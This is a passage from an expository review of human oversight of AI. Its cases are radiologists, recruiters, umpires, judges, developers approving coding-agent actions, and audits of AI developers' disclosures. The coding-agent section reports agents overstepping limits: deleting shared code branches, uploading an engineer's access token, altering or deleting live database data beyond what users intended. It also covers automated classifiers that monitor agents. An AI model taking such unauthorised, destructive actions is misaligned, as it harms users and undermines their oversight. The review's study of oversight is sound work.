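In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess cases drawn from the records of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's history, some with an AI's predictions and some with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm for reading chest X-rays. The researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

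The AI by itself was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain.

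Someone who reasoned correctly could not have done worse with more information. To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's opinions of the same case with and without the AI. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read each of 60 cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

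The researchers described each radiologist's final estimate in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

final estimate = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × own estimate

A person who weighed everything correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. In the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it should have had. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

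A made-up case shows how these two mistakes combine. A radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Only one patient in ten has the condition, so the AI's prediction looks like evidence for it, and with the weights above she raises her estimate to 50%. But if the AI reached 30% from the same shadow she had already taken into account, its prediction gives her no reason to become more confident. In the experiment, radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

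This is evidence that professionals double-count in the way Amin and colleagues' model assumes. But the model also assumes that people give full weight to the AI's clues, and these radiologists gave them far too little. If underweighting had been their only mistake, seeing the AI would still have helped them, though less than it could have.

Saving effort does not explain the result, since radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions. Offering some of them a chance to earn $120 for accuracy also had no significant effect on how the AI changed their performance, but in the maze experiments higher pay reduced overreliance. More effort can help someone who has not looked at the explanation, but it may do little for a radiologist who has looked at all the information and combined it wrongly.

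Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This conclusion depends on average behaviour, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The study judged accuracy against expert opinions rather than facts about the patients, but its main results held under several other definitions of a right answer.

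### Overseers who knew that their AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct an AI's discrimination when its developer tells them about it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

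The 528 applicants were real people. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and recruiters earned more if the person they chose had got more sums right. Borrowers had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Some professionals chose without help, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

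The warning did not change how closely people followed the AI. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI, but the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Yet people did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. A weak influence can still shift the overall result if it is always in the same direction, because it changes some of the close choices.

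Limited attention explains little of this, since the screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, and choosing either applicant took one click. People didn't lack information about the AI either, but they may have had other aims. Following the generic AI paid well, and in interviews with 13 participants, researchers heard that people would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues list the intention to do the job among the conditions for effective oversight, and this seems to have been the condition missing here. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

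EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim. The second is harder to judge because no group had the AI decide alone. The overseers probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have by itself, since they ignored so much of its advice. But they ignored the fair AI's advice in the same way, so they were not specifically correcting discrimination.

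People followed biased advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The four qualified candidates in the Washington experiment had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. With no other differences between the candidates, even a slight preference for the AI's advice would decide the choice. The Joint Research Centre's applicants also differed in education, income, age and interview score, which gave people other reasons to disagree with the AI.

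### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Professional tennis uses a machine to check human calls. Line judges call each ball in or out, and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball to within about 4 mm, then shows the whole stadium where the ball landed. If the call was wrong, Hawk-Eye's result replaces it.

Hawk-Eye is an old technology, but its records are unusually good because it tracked where balls landed whether or not anyone challenged the call, and at some tournaments it did so before players could challenge at all. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to reconstruct the umpires' first calls in 698 men's matches from 2005 to 2008, including 109 in which players could not challenge. The table shows errors per 100 balls that landed within 100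 mm of a line.

| | No challenges | With challenges: first calls | With challenges: after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out balls called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| In balls called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All errors | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The umpires started to call more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate fell by 4.1 points, though that drop alone could be due to chance.

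Umpires may be calling doubtful balls in to avoid disputes, because a wrong "out" call is harder to correct under the rules. When a player's challenge shows that a ball called in was out, the reversal usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues found the same tendency within matches. After the machine reversed a call, umpires became less likely to repeat that type of error, and they reacted more strongly when the reversed call was "out".

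Umpires showed no overall sign of moral hazard, which here would mean becoming careless because challenges could correct their mistakes. After adjustment for differences between matches, the error rate on first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the hardest calls, serves that landed within 20 mm of a line, the error rate was 7.3 percentage points higher than before challenges were introduced.

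Umpires changed how they made calls after Hawk-Eye was introduced, so applying its corrections to their old mistakes gives the wrong estimate of its value. That calculation leaves 10.2 errors per 100 close balls, but the actual figure was 9.0. If both kinds of error are equally bad and corrections do no harm in themselves, the system was worth about 32% more than the estimate. But if calling a ball in when it was out is more than about four times as bad as calling it out when it was in, the system was worth less than the estimate, because umpires had shifted towards the worse error.

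Something similar could happen in a benefits office. Claimants appeal when a clerk wrongly refuses them, but nobody appeals a wrong approval. If the office starts to publicise successful appeals, the clerk may approve more doubtful claims without getting better at judging them. There would then be fewer successful appeals, and a manager who counted only those would think her decisions had improved.

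Challenges were not randomly assigned to tournaments, so other changes might explain some of the shift. A leading official told the researchers that umpires' training had not changed and that they had not been told to call more balls in. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appear in the data both with and without challenges, the contrast between errors just outside and just inside the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The records also cannot separate the effects of embarrassment from those of learning, or show whether umpires would have reacted differently to a human reviewer.

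More recent evidence comes from American baseball, which introduced a similar challenge system in 2026. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Michopoulos and colleagues in which umpires shifted their calls within games when pressure from challenges came more from one side. They also cite a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that umpires adjusted briefly after the system overturned a call.

### Judges and the problem of the right answer

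Unlike a call on whether a ball is in or out, a criminal sentence can't be checked against a clear standard. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who began receiving risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will offend again, when sentencing people for serious crimes. The scores affected their decisions. According to the 2019 version of the paper, defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The 2024 version also reports no detectable fall in imprisonment.

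Judges often departed from the recommendations that went with the scores. There are at least three possible reasons, with different implications for oversight: a judge may know something about the defendant that the score leaves out, she may have a goal other than preventing crime, or she may be making a mistake.

If judges' departures had mostly reflected better information about who would reoffend, they should have improved public safety, but Stevenson and Doleac could not detect any improvement. The departures were systematic, which the researchers take as a sign that judges had objectives besides public safety. For example, a judge might be lenient with a young defendant because his age makes him less to blame, although it also raises his predicted risk. A researcher who scored the decision only by reoffending would count this leniency as an error, even though it served the judge's other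 objective.

Court records have another gap, which Agarwal and colleagues call the selective labels problem. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns what he would have done if released. The cases in which judge and algorithm disagree most therefore often have no outcome to compare. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by having specialists assess every patient, but no panel could determine what a jailed defendant would have done.

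Recommendations can also affect judges without giving them new information. Almog and colleagues describe research by Albright (2026) in which lenient bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. A likely explanation is that a recommendation helps protect the judge from blame if the defendant she releases commits a crime. In Almog's earlier laboratory experiment, people who expected someone to review their reliance on an AI followed it less. Fear of looking bad can evidently make people follow an AI more or less, depending on whether they expect more criticism for ignoring it or for following it.

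### What random assignment and real records can show

Dell'Acqua, Agarwal and colleagues, and Gaudeul and colleagues randomly assigned who saw which AI, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the AI. But to do this, they had to change the work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent one hour judging one skill for a client they might never work for again. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment picked people to add up numbers. The radiologists read cases of patients whose treatment was already over, so nobody's care depended on their readings. This might have made them careless, but their assessments were about as accurate as those of the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, which makes that less likely.

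The umpires and judges were doing their real jobs over several years, with real consequences, but it is hard to say what caused the changes. Better data helped a great deal in tennis, where researchers can at least be sure which calls were wrong, but even perfect records of judges' decisions would not show whether they had decided well.

In field experiments, as in the laboratory, people move towards an AI's advice but not far enough when the advice is good. In the market for AI systems, people who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time used it for only 58% of their decisions. Recruiters overruled an AI that was almost never wrong. People who tried one AI on several tasks moved about half as far as they should have, and radiologists adjusted even less.

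These findings are compatible with the experiments on meals, films and puzzles, in which people accepted too much bad advice. Those experiments included many questions that the AI got wrong, and some used only such questions, so participants had many chances to rely on it too much. The recruiters and radiologists worked with AI that was better than most of them, so they had more chances to rely on it too little. The same person could do both. A radiologist who moves their estimate a quarter of the way towards every AI prediction relies too little on the good ones and too much on the bad ones.

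Disclosing an AI's flaws had uneven effects. Recruiters who knew that their AI was weaker spent longer on each application. Professionals who knew that their AI discriminated followed it as much as others followed the fair AI. One difference is that recruiters could use the accuracy figure to earn their bonus, while professionals warned about discrimination learned that earning more might be unfair to someone else. Information about an AI may change behaviour mainly when overseers have a reason of their own to act on it.

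### Losing the skill to check

Relying on an AI may also erode the skills people need to work without it. A reviewer can start paying attention again on the day the system fails, but cannot regain a lost skill that quickly. To distinguish lost skill from inattention, researchers have to compare how well people work without the AI after long use with how well they worked before.

The recruiters worked with an AI for only one hour, which was too short to show any loss of skill. The radiologists in Vietnam took part for at least six weeks, but they regularly read cases without the AI and so had little chance to get out of practice. Dell'Acqua cites Beane (2019) for the claim that people who hand over too much work can lose skill. Almog and colleagues cite Cho (2024), who studied the same question among baseball umpires who had received automated assistance.

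Tennis umpires' overall accuracy on first calls did not detectably fall in the first three years that players could challenge calls. Umpires still had to call every ball before seeing the machine's result, so they kept practising. A recruiter who reads the AI's recommendation first, or a clerk who starts from a finished draft, may get much less practice at forming her own opinion.

Under the acceptance rule, a small loss of skill could grow. In the earlier example with a high penalty for errors, a user who was right 85% of the time did the task herself because the AI was right only 80% of the time, below the 83.5% required for her to accept its answers. Suppose that after she relies on the AI for a few months during a staff shortage, her own accuracy slips to 81%. The required accuracy is now only 79.5%, so she accepts the AI's answers even when she has time to do the work. Without practice,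 her accuracy slips further, and accepting becomes a better choice each month. Each decision is sensible for her, but together they leave the office without anyone who would notice when the AI handles a kind of case badly.

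## Human approval of coding agents' actions

Developers who work with a coding agent have to judge its actions as well as its recommendations, unlike recruiters and radiologists who use AI only for recommendations. The agent edits code and runs commands on their computers, and a bad command can do damage before there is any finished work to review. The software also logs what users approve, so there are records of this oversight in daily use.

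### How an agent asks permission

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, but not before reading or searching files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company. Agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live service's database. In each case, the agent was trying to do its task but went further than the user intended.

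The main difficulty is the number of approval requests. In the roughly 400,000 sessions analyzed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Many of these actions need no approval, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

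Suppose a request takes 20 seconds to read properly and one request in a thousand is dangerous. A developer who reads every request spends about five and a half hours for each dangerous one she finds. That time is justified if the command would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file, and she has to decide whether to read before she knows which it is. Each request also interrupts her other work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that approvals defeated the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

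Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many similar actions, but bad approvals can also happen because a request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request contained too little information, and a few reports had both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the computer execute whatever the script contains, which even an alert developer could not judge from the request alone.

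### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study that compared human approval with an automated classifier. The classifier is an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which they carried out in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

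Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approval never ran anything dangerous. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only the tester or only the classifier stopped a command, and the rest of this table can be calculated from these figures.

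| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little even as a second check after the classifier. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

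The study is good evidence that people who approve requests while busy with another task can miss a clearly dangerous command, and that an automated check can do much better on the same commands. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own code. The testers had nothing to lose, and under the acceptance rule a person with nothing to lose should approve without reading. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions but not what they noticed, so some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway because they were in a test environment. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, and both should have helped them notice the danger.

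Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study. In tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so attentive people had caught at least some of them. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression". In its August announcement, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

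Low stakes alone probably don't explain why the testers did so badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day, also with nothing real at stake. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the actions it required. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless enough that people could reasonably differ on whether to allow them. For example, thirty participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the blocking rate to 68%.

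Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers in several ways. Of the 18 requests they saw, 7 were out of bounds. Each request described the action in plain language, and they had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad request while working on a coding task. Rare targets are harder to find, as they were for the radiologists who read mammograms, but the radiologists were at least looking for them.

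### Tired, or convinced that the requests are safe

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue so far, but the drop could have other explanations.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than the same people at different times. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. A stronger test would give everyone the same number of requests and randomise where the dangerous one appears.

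Even a real decline in each person's attention could have a cause other than fatigue. A tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to think the next one is harmless too, and rational inattention theory predicts that she will read it less closely. A rest break could help distinguish the two explanations, because it should restore a tired tester's attention but give her no reason to think the requests have become more dangerous.

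### Requests approved and plans rejected

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier post. This rate is weak evidence of how well they review requests, and it covers only the requests they still receive. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off.

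The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do not seem to approve whatever appears on the screen. Plans may deserve more attention because one plan can set the direction of a whole task, and the user knows better than the agent what she wants. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

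For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into planning because correcting a design beforehand was easier than changing the code later. Some then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. A developer who does this can read the plan carefully and still miss a command that departs from it.

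The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much more closely people read plans, because plans probably also give them more to object to. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To measure attention, researchers would have to put known faults into both plans and permission requests.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that agents did under manual approval and under automatic review by the classifier. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Agents did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with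 automatic review.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless automatic ones, the harmful share is 10/159 = 6.3% for manual approval and 10/417 = 2.4% for automatic review. The safety systems could flag more harmless automatic sessions if they flagged sessions for alarming attempts that the classifier had blocked. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, making manual approval look safer. Checking for bias would require knowing how many sessions each mode had in total and how many harmful ones the safety systems missed.

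Automatic review was also still optional in May and June, so the users who turned it on may have differed from the rest in skill or in the work they gave the agent. Manual approval does not guarantee that anyone saw the harmful command, because many users had written rules that approved broad classes of commands without asking. Automatic review suspends the broadest of these rules, but manual mode leaves them in force. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study, but it cannot show how much harm the classifier prevented.

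### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

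One interpretation is that users become less careful as approval becomes routine. Anthropic favours the view that experienced users shift their attention to where it is more useful, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking every step. The company describes the higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

There are less flattering explanations for the rise in interruptions. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but with automatic approval she has to interrupt it. Assuming equally long sessions and unchanged habits within each mode, the shift to automatic approval would explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. That difference is so large that something else probably changed too. Anthropic suggests harder tasks as one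 possibility. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

Users' reasons for interrupting agents also offer limited evidence that they supervise vigilantly. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

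Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand if the damage is immediate. A user who sees the agent take a wrong approach can redirect it and lose a few minutes of work. But if the agent deletes a database, the user may read the command too late to stop it. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work anyway, and instead gave them small tasks and reviewed the results. But the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and agents' longest turns grew considerably in the following months.

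Surveys give some support to both readings. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where closer attention should be useful. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they reviewed both code and actions. Of the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey therefore does not clearly show that users moved their attention from actions to code, which would have made the most careful code reviewers the least careful approvers, or that some users were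 more careful than others about both.

Other results in this survey suggest that people do not reliably pay more attention when the stakes are higher. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. People who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. However, respondents were least likely to approve an action without close review when it involved reading passwords or other sensitive files. The survey was exploratory and relied on self-reports, and developers of high-risk systems might have had other protections that made individual approvals matter less.

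### The reasons users give

Logs record that someone approved a request but not why. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its work without checking it closely. The users' examples included writing and research as well as coding agents.

Many of the participants' reasons fit the idea that people weigh the value of a check against the effort it takes. One participant would not use AI output directly in high-value work but accepted it when little was at stake. Another accepted lower quality when in a rush. A third checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it did well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Participants also checked less when a task did not interest them.

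Their attention did not always move to a more important part of the agent's work. One participant scrolled through YouTube while the agent was busy, and another did something else and came back to inspect the result. This may have been the best use of their time, but it differs from the active monitoring that Anthropic describes. Several looked closely only when something visibly failed, so a command that exposed a password without causing an error would not prompt them to check.

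Other participants seem to have become less careful. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another knew that the checking was inadequate and called this a "discipline problem". A third started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The two readings are compatible, because people can decide to stop checking for good reasons and then fail to notice when those reasons no longer apply.

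The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers asked participants to recall times when they had checked too little. Participants could not report lapses they never noticed, and they may have thought of sensible reasons, such as low stakes, only afterwards. The interviews also cannot establish whether the stakes were low or the confidence was justified. Self-reports about permissions have the same weakness. Almost half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read requests carefully. Anthropic's experiment involved different people, but its 13.6% catch rate is a reason to want evidence beyond these self-reports.

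Dissanayake and colleagues also tested confidence directly in a laboratory study, in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Someone who checks only when she feels unsure would have skipped many of the tasks that needed a check. The study tested faults in code rather than dangerous commands, but people who supervise an agent's actions also have to decide when to look more closely.

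In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked something beyond what the study required, but they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work, which would not necessarily reveal the defect. Participants seemed to do better right after a task with a visible failure, fixing 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so this is only weak evidence that renewed care fades quickly.

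Halfway through the study, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they made extra checks no more often. Practice may have contributed, but the checks were better targeted. A developer who approves a risky command that happens to do no harm gets no such feedback.

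## Audits and case reports of what AI developers disclose

The benefits clerk would read drafts about back payments more closely if she knew how often they were wrong. If anyone has calculated that error rate, the developer has it, and the clerk's office, the claimant and the regulator can't see it. Evidence on how much developers tell outsiders comes from audits of what they publish and from cases in which outsiders later learned what they had missed.

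### What thirteen companies publish

A foundation model is a large AI model with many uses, such as the language model behind the clerk's drafts. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that build these models on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays for data labour. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40 points out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release.

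The average rose from 37 in the first edition to 58 in the second, then fell sharply. These shifts may not reflect real changes in transparency, because the researchers changed their method each time.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Same 100 | 58 |
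| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers prepared the other six | Revised, some stricter | 40 |

Much of the first rise in disclosure came from asking developers for information. While preparing their reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), developers each disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators, on average.

The later fall is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45, so they account for roughly 5 of the 18 points. Stricter indicators probably account for some of the rest. Measuring how much companies' disclosure fell would require scoring the same companies on the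 same questions in both years. The sources of information also differed. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the researchers prepared the reports for six companies, including Anthropic, while Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own.

Wan and colleagues found the largest American developers in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. If the unraveling argument held for these companies, all but the worst would want to disclose.

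The index measures openness rather than quality. A developer can earn a point by publishing a bad test result, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are better. Every indicator also counts equally, although a benefits office might prefer a single error rate on back payments to most of them.

### An assessor inside Anthropic

Researchers who score public documents can count the gaps but can't see the missing information. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, study from inside the company how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing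 power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessors were very uncertain, and a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

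Outsiders can examine some of the evidence for this. On an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably wonder whether the pace of progress had doubled or hardly changed.

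According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore knows that METR saw nothing likely to stop progress from accelerating further, but can't judge where or how hard it looked.

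Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR itself is more guarded, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anyone who accepts the conclusion is therefore trusting METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, which limits the damage from redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, many people did not become suspicious when a sender stayed silent, so telling readers that something was withheld should help.

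Redactions on this scale are not typical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The report concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies might be misaligned. Evidence about that risk may have been less useful to competitors than evidence about how to do research faster.

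### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI's contribution to its research. METR's staff could also compare this section with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the differences. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

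The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with Anthropic's estimate of 1.97, but someone who read only that statement could just as well have imagined 1.4. METR found that the report had understated the acceleration and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the private version, Anthropic also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, which gave it some reason to describe the speed-up as below 2. But the public statement conveyed less uncertainty than the company's own staff had.

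The unraveling model does not cover this kind of statement, because sellers in the model either prove their quality or stay silent. A real developer can also publish something true and choose how to word it. Someone who had read only the public version could not have noticed this.

The understatement did not change METR's view of the danger at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and such a threshold is of little use if outsiders learn in November that models may have crossed it in July.

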